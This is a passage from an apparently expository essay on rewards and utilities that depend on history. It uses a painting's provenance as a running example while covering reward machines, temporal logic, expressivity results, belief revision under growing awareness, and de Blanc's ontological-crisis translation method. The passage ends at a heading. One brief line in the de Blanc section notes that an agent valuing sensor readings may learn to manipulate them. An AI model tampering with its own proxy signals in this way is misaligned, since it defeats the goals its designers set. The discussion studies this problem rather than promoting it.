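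Another collector might think a copy is worse if it replaced a destroyed original than if the wall had only ever held copies. That collector has to distinguish three groups of pasts, which takes two bits. So the size of the record depends on a person's values as well as on what can happen.

### A logic of the past

Building such records by hand becomes difficult when there are many events to track. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, proposed stating the rewards in a temporal logic and letting an algorithm construct the larger model. Their logic adds two operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". "Previously f" is true if f was true one step ago. "f since g" is true if g was true at some point and f has been true at every step after that. In this logic, a short formula can define an original:

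no swap since the artist hung the picture

The algorithm uses the fact that "f since g" is true now if g is true now, or if f is true now and "f since g" was true one step ago. So the picture is an original today if the artist hung it today, or if nobody swapped it today and it was an original yesterday. Evaluating the formula takes only one bit from the past, the same bit that remained after Moore's algorithm.

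The simplest version of the method labels each state with every part of the formulas that is true there, which often records more than necessary. A more careful version first works out which parts could still affect a reward, but Thiébaux and colleagues note that this step can take a lot of computation. Some rewards need a large record with either version. If a reward depends on whether the gallery was open exactly ten days ago, the agent has to remember ten bits, one for each of the last ten days, because each day will affect a reward ten days later.

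### Reward machines

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 to bring the same idea to reinforcement learning. A reward machine is an automaton with a finite number of states that runs alongside the environment. According to the definition in *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds such machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and connects them to images, a labelling function L first picks out which of a fixed list of propositions are true in the environment's state s. One of these might be "a swap is taking place". The machine then moves from its current state u to a new state

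u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s))

and the agent receives the reward δᵣ(u, u′).

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must find equipment, then find platinum or gold, then go to a market. The reward comes only at the market, so the reward machine needs one state for having found platinum and another for having found gold. In an ordinary reward machine, each of these states would lead to a fixed reward. The paper extends the method to rewards that vary at random.

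Reward machines can express some rewards that the logic of the past cannot. Thiébaux and colleagues mention a reward for keeping some condition true throughout an even number of steps. No formula with "previously" and "since" can express this reward, but a machine that alternates between two states can tell odd steps from even ones.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that if the agent can observe the machine's exact state, the reward no longer depends on anything earlier. But somebody has to specify the labels and transitions correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) avoids a separate labelling function by using transitions that test the environment's state directly, with conditions such as "the temperature is above 30 degrees". *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns both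 the symbols and the machine from the rewards. That saves work, but a learned record could track a painting's certificate instead of its origin.

### What rewards on the given state cannot express

Some tasks can be expressed with a reward only if the state records part of the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that some tasks of each kind cannot be expressed by any reward on the given states and actions. In one example, a robot on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. This makes four policies acceptable, one for each direction, but no reward based on the robot's position and move makes all four better than every other policy. If the state also records the direction of the robot's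 first move, the reward can favour repeating it.

A record doesn't help with every such task. In another of the paper's examples, the task requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Policies that differ only in that state produce the same history, so even a utility function over histories assigns them the same utility.

The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward on the given state or determines that none exists. A designer could use it to check whether a task needs a record of the past. The researchers tried it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tested, no suitable reward existed for at least some of the sets.

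Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start instead from preferences over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, then some utility function u over histories represents them. We can always turn u into rewards by making the reward for a step t after a history h equal to the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

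But this reward can depend on the entire history. For it to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose we add a step t to the beginning of two histories, A and B. The axiom requires this to multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

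u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest.

Paul's preferences violate the fifth axiom. If he has made the original, keeping the picture is better than selling it by 10 − 6 = 4. If he has bought a copy, keeping it is worse by 2. No single number can give 4 when multiplied by one nonnegative factor and −2 when multiplied by another. Marta's preferences pass this test, because her difference is 4 in both cases. Paul's problem disappears if he can observe the record, because "keeps an original" and "keeps a copy" are then different steps and can have different rewards.

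Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, questions whether preferences over histories should satisfy even the standard axioms, because people often judge what happened by comparing it with what could have happened. Pitis therefore starts from preferences over possible futures, but still finds that an agent that combines goals with different discount rates may need a record of the past.

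In Pitis's example, a day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. Each day of delay halves the value of play but reduces the value of work by only a tenth. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But if it repeats the same calculation each morning, it will play forever, which is worth only 1.00.

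The agent can avoid this by remembering how much each goal has been discounted so far, which takes one number per goal instead of the full history. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing for another day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 for the play and 0.9 × 2.70 for the work, or 2.68 in total, so the agent starts working.

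Neither of these goals is about the past. The record only keeps the agent to its original plan, and Pitis doubts that an agent should always stick to such a plan, because doing so means its first-day preferences override all later ones. Pitis suggests, among other things, gradually reducing the weight of earlier preferences.

### How the formalisms compare

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective according to which rankings of policies they can express. Three of them form a scale from states to histories, on which each can express everything the previous one can, and more:

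| Formalism | What value can depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | The current step | A point for each day a picture hangs on the wall |
| Reward machines | The current step and a finite record | A point for each day the artist's own canvas hangs there |
| Functions from trajectories to numbers | The whole trajectory | A point if nobody ever swaps the picture, and otherwise nothing |

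Reward machines cannot express the last example because they discount later rewards. If a careless owner creates a one-in-a-billion chance of a swap every day, forever, a swap will almost certainly happen eventually, so the value falls from 1 to 0. With discounted rewards, such a tiny change in the owner's policy could affect the value only slightly.

Linear temporal logic can express "nobody ever swaps the picture". But each formula is only true or false of a trajectory, so it cannot rank three fixed plans from best to worst in a world without chance, whereas Markov rewards sometimes can. Subramani and colleagues therefore find that neither temporal logic nor reward machines can express everything the other can. Bacchus and colleagues avoid the restriction to two values by attaching a number to each formula.

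Some objectives cannot be expressed even as functions of whole trajectories. One example is wanting a certain trajectory to have a probability of at least 50 per cent, without caring whether the probability is any higher. When only finitely many trajectories are possible, such an objective violates one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Someone who accepts those axioms therefore has little reason to want anything more expressive than a utility function over trajectories.

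The comparison covers only policies that depend on the present state alone, which is an awkward restriction when the subject is memory. For agents that can remember, the three formalisms in the table keep the same order, though some of the paper's other rankings change.

### Values that need a longer memory

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish only finitely many groups of pasts and cannot count without limit. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), the reward can depend on the history only through which of a finite set of regular expressions it matches. A regular expression is a pattern that a finite automaton can check.

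Suppose Ann wants to have done Bob exactly as many favours as he has done her. If Bob is three favours ahead, three favours from Ann will make them even, but if he is five ahead, they won't. The same argument works for any two different numbers, so there are infinitely many groups of pasts, and no finite record can distinguish them all.

In practice there is usually a limit. If neither of them will be more than 500 favours ahead, there are only 1,001 possibilities, which fit into ten bits. Researchers have also given reward machines larger memories. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, from which the machine can remove only the latest item. A stack would suit tracking a painting that one museum lends to a second and the second lends to a third, if it has to go back the same way. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025)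 uses a memory that can hold text and numbers, and reports that earlier machines with at least two counters can in principle carry out any computation.

State augmentation offers no advantage if every detail of the past matters. If a collector valued every possible sequence of owners and dates differently, no two sequences would be equivalent, and the smallest record would be the whole sequence. Such values are probably rare. People who care about a painting's provenance tend to care about who made it and whether anyone stole or replaced it, not how many days each owner had it.

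### Records that people keep together

The record is part of the agent's model and need not correspond to a physical feature, so state augmentation doesn't support the claim that value depends on the present microstate alone. It does show that valuing provenance doesn't usually require a utility function over every detail of history, since a function of the present state and a few bits about the past is often enough.

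To use the record, an agent has to store it somewhere physical, such as its memory. The stored version can be wrong, so the agent may have only an estimate of the record, like Paul's probability that he made his picture.

Groups of people also keep such records. A protocol abstraction is a variable that people add to their world model, along with agreed rules for how events change it. A causal abstraction instead groups things that have similar effects. Pressure is a causal abstraction, since many arrangements of molecules push on the walls of a container in the same way. A protocol abstraction need not have any effects of its own.

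House ownership, for example, can be modeled as an automaton whose state is the owner's name. A sale or gift by the owner changes the name, and a forged deed does not. The land register is another automaton, whose state changes whenever a clerk makes an entry. The two agree as long as clerks enter every valid transfer and nothing else, but after one mistake they can disagree for a long time. Suppose Frank forges a deed to Erin's house, and a clerk records it. Frank then sells the house to Grace, who doesn't know about the forgery, and a clerk accurately records that sale. The register now names Grace, but under these rules Erin still owns the house, because Frank never owned it.

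The register can be wrong about who owns a house, even if it is the only record anyone can look up. A court that hears evidence of the forgery can correct the register, but it needs the rules to determine the right entry. If ownership were nothing more than what the register shows, no entry could be a mistake. A country could adopt a different rule, under which whoever is named in the register owns the house. Ownership would then depend only on the present state, and a successful forger would become the owner.

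The painting's record also depends partly on convention. Restorers replace varnish and fill in lost paint, and someone has to decide how much replacement counts as a swap.

### Whether a utility function over histories is empty

Rohin Shah observed that any behavior is optimal under some utility function over histories. This leads to the objection that attributing such a function to an agent rules out no behavior. Limiting how much of the past the state can record partly answers this objection.

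Suppose a lamp is red or green each day, and an agent goes left or right after looking at it. Over ten days, the agent could have seen any of 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰ = 2,046 sequences of colours when it makes a move. A complete description of its behaviour specifies a move for each sequence, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible behaviours, a number with 616 digits.

Now suppose the agent's rewards depend only on the lamp, its move and a one-bit record. The record starts at 0, and the agent updates it using the old bit and the lamp's colour. Suppose also that the lamp's next colour depends at most on its present colour and the agent's move, and that the agent discounts an endless future at a constant rate. If there are no ties, the agent's best move depends only on the bit and the colour. These have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules for choosing a move and 16 for updating the bit, which gives at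 most 16 × 16 = 256 behaviours. Ties must be excluded because an agent indifferent between all histories could do anything, even without a record.

One weakness of this answer is that observers usually see what an agent does on one occasion, not what it would do after every possible sequence. A reward machine that counts the days and rewards whichever move the agent made on each day can fit any ten moves. The limit restricts what a machine can fit only if the record is small compared with the number of observations. Different machines can also account for the same behaviour, which is why *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) describes inferring a reward machine from behaviour as an ill-posed problem. It defines a minimal machine as one with the fewest states among those that lead to the same behaviour.

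A preference isn't necessarily sensible just because it requires only a small record, either. Someone could value only paintings whose artists sneezed while working on them, and one bit would be enough to record that. Ann's wish to be even with Bob is much more reasonable, though it may require a larger record.

How we limit the memory also matters. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) groups two histories together if no agent with a certain amount of memory could tell their futures apart within a certain time. Like causal states, these groups don't separate the histories with the fire from those without it. To let the state record provenance, we have to group histories by their value to the agent and limit the number of groups.

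The effect of limiting the record also depends on the world model. In a coarse model, the present state contains little information about the past, so a small record restricts which behaviours a utility function can favour. But under the one-to-one dynamics of textbook mechanics, each microstate has only one possible past. A label could then apply to exactly those microstates that the agent reaches by behaving in some arbitrary way, and a utility function could reward that label without any record. The limit therefore has to cover the labels as well as the record, perhaps by allowing only labels with a short definition in terms of the model's objects.

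## How a finer model can replace an origin by its trace

If a collector's world model records only that a painting is on the wall, the collector has to remember the painting's origin to predict what a laboratory will find in the paint. If the model also includes the pigments, the present state may be enough for that prediction. The pigments might then seem able to replace the origin in the collector's values as well.

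### When grouped states need a memory

A Markov chain is a process with the Markov property and a fixed table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, give the condition under which someone can group the states of a chain and still have a Markov chain, wherever the process starts. They call a chain lumpable if it meets this condition. For any groups A and B, the probability of moving into B must be the same from every state in A:

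P(B | s) = P(B | s′) for all s and s′ in A

Their example is the weather in the Land of Oz:

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Rain and snow can form a single group, "bad weather", because the chance of a nice day tomorrow is 1/4 after either. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) point out in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* that swapping rain and snow leaves the table of transition probabilities unchanged.

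Nice weather and snow cannot be grouped into a single "no rain" state, because the chance of rain tomorrow is 1/2 after a nice day but 1/4 after a snowy one. Suppose someone records only whether it rained. If yesterday was rainy and today is not, today is equally likely to be nice or snowy, so the chance of rain tomorrow is ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8. After a second day without rain, snow is four times as likely as nice weather, because one nice day never follows another, and the chance of rain is 3/10. After a third, it is 9/28, or about 0.32. The chance keeps changing by smaller amounts with each further day without rain, so an exact forecast requires a count of the days since it last rained, and no fixed number of past days is always enough. Someone who distinguishes all three kinds of weather can make the forecast from today's weather alone.

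Kemeny and Snell explain that the past helps prediction because it is evidence about which state within the group the process is in. The past doesn't help if every state in the group leads to the same predictions, as with rain and snow, or if every possible past leaves the same probabilities for the states within the group.

Both situations are unusual. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) describes it as well known that merging states typically destroys the Markov property. According to *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012), lumpable chains are nowhere dense among Markov chains, so an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can make any lumpable chain unlumpable.

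Atay and colleagues give an example with 100 people in two communities of 50. At each step, one person looks at another's opinion, more often within their own community, and either copies it or takes the opposite view. The total number of supporters of an opinion is not enough to predict the next total as well as possible, because the next total also depends on how the supporters are split between the communities. Past totals give some evidence about this split, but a model that counts the supporters in each community separately needs no memory of the past.

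Atay and colleagues also prove that knowing the present fine state improves a prediction of the next coarse state at least as much as knowing all the earlier coarse states does. A sufficiently fine description of the present can therefore always replace a coarse history for prediction.

### From the delivery to the pigment

Suppose an artist always used lead white, while copyists use titanium white. Helen, a collector, has a model in which a painting is either present or absent. Tomorrow a laboratory will test the white paint in her picture. The test will find lead white in an original but not in a copy, so "painting present" groups together states that lead to opposite results. To predict the result with this model, Helen has to remember whether the picture came from the artist's studio or a copyist's workshop. If she adds pigments to her model, she can predict the result from the present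 state without knowing where the picture came from.

Her values can change in the same way, from history-based in the coarse model to state-based in the finer one. Suppose she values an original at 10 and a copy at 0. In the coarse model, she needs a one-bit record of the delivery to express this. In the finer model, she could write V(lead white) = 10 and V(titanium white) = 0. As long as every original contains lead white and no copy does, this gives the right value after every delivery without any record.

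In the coarse model, the delivery explains the test result, but in the finer model the pigment explains it and the origin makes no further difference, like the inert label that changed from "original" to "copy". Losing a causal role in this way is not a good reason to stop valuing something. Atoms have a causal role in chemistry but perhaps none in quantum field theory, where the behaviour of the fields may already account for everything atoms seemed to do. Even if so, a chemist is not mistaken to want a pure sample of gold.

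A finer model does not always provide a substitute for the origin. Adding the room's temperature would not help Helen, and a perfect copying machine leaves no present difference between the original and the copy for any model to include.

Where a substitute does exist, a forger can separate it from the origin by painting a copy with lead white. The artist could also have run out of lead white one day and used titanium white. Helen then has to choose between two utility functions that agreed in all the cases she had thought about:

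| Picture | Value if the origin counts | Value if the trace counts |
|---|---|---|
| Original with lead white | 10 | 10 |
| Copy with titanium white | 0 | 0 |
| Copy with lead white | 0 | 10 |
| Original with titanium white | 10 | 0 |

If the trace counts, she should be willing to give up almost 10 units of value to have a copyist use lead white, but if the origin counts, the copyist's choice of paint is worth nothing to her, except perhaps as a way to deceive other people.

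She could look for a trace that is harder to forge. A still finer model might distinguish old lead white from new, and she could value only the old kind. But a better forger could scrape old paint from a worthless picture of the same period, and she would face the same choice again. Alternatively, she can add her record of the delivery to the finer model, so that "lead white, from a copyist" and "lead white, from the studio" are different states. The finer model lets her express her old preference more easily in ordinary cases, but she doesn't have to express it that way.

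### What the old values imply

Helen's old values might be expected to settle the matter, since she already had a value for copies and the forger's picture is a copy. In the decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, people assign both probabilities and values to propositions. The value of a proposition A must be an average of its values with and without any further proposition B:

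V(A) = P(B | A) × V(A and B) + P(not-B | A) × V(A and not-B)

Let A be "this is a copy" and B be "it contains lead white". Suppose that 1 copy in 100 contains lead white and that copies are still worth 0 on average. If Helen values a copy with lead white at 10, as highly as an original, the value x of the other copies must satisfy

0 = 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × x

so x is about −0.10. She can therefore switch from valuing the origin to valuing the trace by making a tiny adjustment to the value of ordinary copies. If she instead values both kinds of copy at 0, the average is also 0. Her old values allow either answer.

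Her old choices wouldn't reveal the difference either. Whenever she chose between an original and a copy, or between lotteries over them, the two new utility functions would have led to the same choice, provided that 1 in 100 of the copies on offer contained lead white.

The adjustment grows if more copies carry the trace:

| Share of copies with lead white | Value of the other copies if those with lead white are worth 10 |
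|---|---|
| 1% | −0.10 |
| 10% | −1.11 |
| 50% | −10 |

At 50 per cent, if Helen valued the trace, she would have to think an ordinary copy is as far below 0 as an original is above it. She may well find that unacceptable, but the averaging rule by itself doesn't exclude it, because the rule gives one equation for two unknown values.

More detailed old preferences would give more equations. Suppose Helen already distinguished between two dealers and valued copies from either of them at 0. She now learns that 1 per cent of one dealer's copies contain lead white, and 50 per cent of the other's. If the dealer makes no difference to the value of a copy once the pigment is known, then

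0.01 × y + 0.99 × x = 0
0.5 × y + 0.5 × x = 0

where y is the value of a copy with lead white. The only solution is x = y = 0, so the trace is worth nothing in a copy. That seems to vindicate the origin. However, Helen was indifferent between the dealers before she knew that their copies differed, and she could reasonably give up that indifference now.

The averaging rule doesn't determine whether she should do so, because it relates only the values she holds at one time. Even with a single dealer, she could decide that her old value of 0 was for ordinary copies. If she keeps ordinary copies at 0 and values copies with lead white at 10, copies are worth 0.1 on average, which satisfies the rule. To exclude this, she would need a reason to keep her old averages when she thinks of new distinctions.

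### Theories of growing awareness

Economists and philosophers have studied how people should change their attitudes when they think of new possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two ways of becoming aware of them. Suppose you are wondering which film your local cinema will show, and you consider French and German films, thrillers and comedies. If you realise that the film's language might be easy or difficult, you split the old possibilities, which is called refinement. If you realise that the film might be a drama, you add a new possibility, which is called expansion. Helen's discovery of pigments is a refinement.

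Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, start with lists of acts and consequences. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If someone discovers a third act, each state splits in two, because the new act could have either consequence. If they discover a third consequence instead, there are 3² = 9 states. Under Karni and Vierø's rule for beliefs, old events keep their relative probabilities. If you thought a German film was twice as likely as a French one, you should still think so after noticing that the language may be difficult.

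Karni and Vierø propose an axiom of invariant risk preferences, under which a person's ranking of lotteries over consequences does not depend on which acts they are considering. The axiom preserves Helen's preference for an original over an ordinary copy. But in this theory people discover new consequences and never split existing ones. To fit the theory, Helen would have to treat "copy with lead white" as a new consequence and use "copy" only for copies without lead white. She could then rank a copy with lead white anywhere without violating the axiom.

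*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2016) does allow people to split outcomes. Dietrich proves that six axioms hold if and only if a person maximises expected utility at each stage and revises their utilities and probabilities by three rules. The rule for utilities applies only to outcomes that stay the same, whose new utilities must equal the old ones multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. For example, Helen's outcomes might also include a poster and a bare wall. If she valued a poster exactly halfway between a bare wall and an original before splitting "copy", she must still do so afterwards.

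The rule does not apply to the two kinds of copy, because neither was an outcome before, so the old value of a copy need not lie between the new ones. Helen could rank both kinds above an original without breaking any of the three rules, although Jeffrey's rule would forbid this if she kept her old averages.

An example of Dietrich's about beliefs suggests why a theory might allow this, though it may seem too permissive. Someone may think a war between two countries is likely until they consider that one of the countries would have to attack first, and that neither is likely to. They held their old belief because they had not analysed the possibility. Helen may similarly have valued copies at 0 without considering what kinds there were, and if so, it is unclear why she should keep to that number.

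Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the rule about relative probabilities is not a general requirement of rationality. In their cinema example, you realise that the film's language may be difficult, and that the owner is simple-minded and probably prefers films in easy language. You associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller rather than a comedy. The relative probabilities of the two genres have changed, although you have only refined the possibilities.

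One could defend the rule by saying that, in the example, you first notice the distinction and then separately learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be odd, spontaneous learning with nothing to explain it. They conclude that there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that a new distinction affects and those it leaves alone. Similarly, once Helen thinks about pigments, she may remember that the dealer refused to let anyone test the paint, and become less confident that the picture on her wall is an original.

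Pettigrew gives a similar example in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*. You know nothing about Jan's politics and give probability 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, and reasonably give probability 1/4 to each of the four positions. Your probability that Jan is a liberal rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

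Pettigrew also takes six arguments for the standard rule for learning from evidence and applies them to growing awareness. There they support three different rules instead of one. The first permits any new beliefs, the second imposes fairly modest constraints, and the third is implausibly strict. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

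This matters for Helen's values because the averaging rule depends on her probabilities. If she knows nothing about copyists' paints, she might think a copy equally likely to contain lead white or titanium white. To value the trace at 10 and keep her old average, she would have to value ordinary copies at −10. If she later learned that only 1 copy in 100 contains lead white, she would only have to value ordinary copies at about −0.10. It would be strange for the value of an ordinary copy to depend so heavily on how many forgers use lead white. The easiest ways to avoid this are to value both kinds of copy equally or to let the average change.

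Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, also propose a rule for preferences. If you expect that between now and some later time you will only become aware of more possibilities, you should not predict that your ranking of two acts will change. Someone who now prefers going to the beach but expects to prefer staying at home once they have thought of more possibilities would be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home, and so to ensure that they act on a less informed view.

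This is a reasonable argument, but it restricts only changes that people predict. Helen had no view about whether she would come to value lead white in copies, because she had never thought about pigments. After the refinement, she can adopt either utility function without violating the rule. Steele and Stefánsson also don't try to say which basic values people should have.

So none of these theories settles Helen's case, and her reasons for preferring originals are a better guide. If she wanted originals because they sell for more, she should value lead white in a copy for as long as it convinces buyers. If she wanted a canvas that the artist had worked on, the forger's choice of paint gives her no reason to value the copy. Someone with no settled reason may have to decide what to care about, and several answers will probably be consistent with their past preferences.

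### Attaching value to propositions

Helen could also avoid defining her values in terms of pigments or particles. The researcher Abram Demski defends this approach in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. Demski argues against a view he calls "reductive utility", which assumes that a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences assign a number to each such world, and that a computer program could calculate this number to any desired accuracy from a description of the world.

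On the reductive view, someone who cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Helen would similarly need a procedure for detecting originals in a description of particles, and a new one each time physics changed. Few people who value originals have such a procedure.

Demski also argues that requiring computability excludes some intelligible preferences. Suppose you get 10 units of value if you push a button on any day and −10 if you never do. A program that reads through the days of a possible world can report 10 when it reaches a day you push the button. If you never push it, the program searches forever, because no finite number of days can show that you never will. The objective that nobody ever swaps a picture has the same structure, with a swap in place of the push.

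The alternative uses the version of Jeffrey's theory that the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped to develop. It assigns probabilities and values directly to propositions, without assuming that complete worlds exist. Perhaps every proposition, however detailed, leaves out something that a further proposition could specify. Propositions about tables and chairs have the same standing as propositions about quarks. The values must obey the averaging rule, but the agent doesn't have to calculate the value of a coarse proposition from the values of finer ones.

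In the button example, the agent only needs a probability p that it will ever push the button, so it never has to evaluate an endless future. The expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), which is 8 if p is 0.9. If the agent puts off the push for a week and p falls to 0.6, the expected value falls to 2. Demski prefers a further version based on logical induction, a theory of reasoning for agents that cannot work out all the consequences of what they know. In that version, an agent may revise its expectations in any way that a bettor could not exploit too easily.

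This suits provenance quite well. Helen can give a value of 10 to "the artist painted this canvas" without knowing what it implies about pigments. When she learns about the pigments, she can add the proposition "this canvas contains lead white" and keep both. The finer description doesn't automatically take precedence over the coarser one, so she has no general reason to replace the origin with its trace.

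A reviewer of the post objected that it offers at best a hint of how to deal with changes in an agent's world model. A complete theory would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how their values change with new observations. The reviewer considered infra-Bayesian physicalism a solution to the same problem, though one with caveats. That theory keeps utility functions but replaces ordinary expected values with a different kind of expectation. If the reviewer is right, changes of world model don't force anyone to abandon utility functions.

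The objection about incompleteness seems right. The averaging rule left the value of the forger's copy open, and moving from worlds to propositions does not change that. The proposal helps more by letting Helen keep a value she cannot yet express in physical terms. It works most easily when the new model adds pigments to a world that still contains artists and canvases. If the new model describes only fields or particles, she still has to decide which of its histories count as the artist painting this canvas.

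## Translating a utility function over histories into a new model

An artificial agent that has just replaced its world model cannot compare plans until it can evaluate the new model's histories, so it needs a rule for translating its utility function. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed such a rule for utility functions over states. In his terms, an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal may have no clear meaning in its new ontology. For example, an agent might have learned to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms.

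An agent that cares only about its sensor readings avoids such crises, because the possible sequences of readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers want the agent to affect its environment in certain ways, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

### A map between two models

De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a hidden state that depends on the act and the previous state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on the new state. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states after act x, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of the signals in each state. The old and new models have the same possible acts and signals, but the old model uses the matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one uses T₁ˣ and A₁.

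A stochastic map φ gives each new state s a probability of corresponding to each old state r. The new utility of s is then an average of old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r)

To find φ, the method looks only at the structure of the models and ignores the names of the states. It also uses a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, although this is usually not a true inverse. Ideally, the maps would let each model simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. An agent could then predict the effect of an act in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the old laws and translating the result back:

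φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The same should hold with the models reversed, and both models should predict the same signals.

The match is rarely perfect, so de Blanc measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probabilities are p and the approximate ones are q, the divergence is Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when they are the same and infinite when the approximation gives no chance to something that can happen. With D as the sum of the divergences of a matrix's columns, the best pair of maps minimises

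Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrices the wrong size to multiply. The version above follows the paper's description in words.)

### The corridor with an extra square

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

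No exact map exists between these two models. New square 1 must correspond to old square 1, because no other old square shows the left end. If the agent then moves right three times, it reaches square 4 in both models, but square 4 shows the right end only in the old model.

De Blanc used a hill-climbing program, which starts with random maps and keeps making small improvements. The best result of ten runs gave these probabilities:

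| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the middle square is uncertain. The new right end has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, so the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

The map is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. Old squares 2 and 3 return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, but the new middle square does so with a probability of only 0.276. Predictions made through the old model are also inaccurate. An agent that moves right from the new middle square lands on new square 4, but it would predict that square with a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, and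 the right end with a probability of about 0.50. These errors don't affect the original goal, because the right end has an exact counterpart.

### Three translations of one walk

Suppose the agent's old utility was 1 if it ever visited old square 3, and 0 otherwise. This utility depends on the agent's history, because the visit still counts after the agent has left. In the new corridor, the agent starts on square 2 and moves right, left, right and left, so it visits squares 2, 3, 2, 3, 2. New square 2 certainly corresponds to old square 2, so the utility depends on the two visits to new square 3. Each has a 0.496 probability of being a visit to old square 3.

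De Blanc's paper deals only with utilities over states, but one can use his matrix to calculate the utility of this walk in at least three ways. With *separate draws*, chance decides afresh at each visit which old square the middle square is, so the utility is

1 − (1 − 0.496)² ≈ 0.75

With a *single draw*, one random draw determines the whole walk, so the utility is 0.496. With a *replay*, the agent translates only its starting square and applies the same four moves under the old laws. This takes it through old squares 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, so the utility is 1.

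| Translation | Old histories and their probabilities | Expected visits to old square 3 | Utility of the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 2,2,2,2,2 (0.254); 2,3,2,2,2 (0.250); 2,2,2,3,2 (0.250); 2,3,2,3,2 (0.246) | 0.992 | 0.746 |
| Single draw | 2,2,2,2,2 (0.504); 2,3,2,3,2 (0.496) | 0.992 | 0.496 |
| Replay | 2,3,2,3,2 (1) | 2 | 1 |

If the agent had wanted to visit old square 3 as often as possible, separate draws and a single draw would have given the same answer. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so for any sum of state utilities we need only the probabilities at each step, which φ gives. Whether the agent visited old square 3 at all also depends on how the two draws are related, which φ does not specify. So φ allows any utility from 0.496 to 0.992, with higher values if the second visit tends to count when the first does not. A replay can give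 1 because it uses φ only for the starting square.

To translate a utility function over histories, the agent therefore needs a map between histories. If K(g | h) is the probability that the new history h corresponds to the old history g, then

U₁(h) = Σ K(g | h) × U₀(g)

The three translations are different choices of K.

### Choosing between the translations

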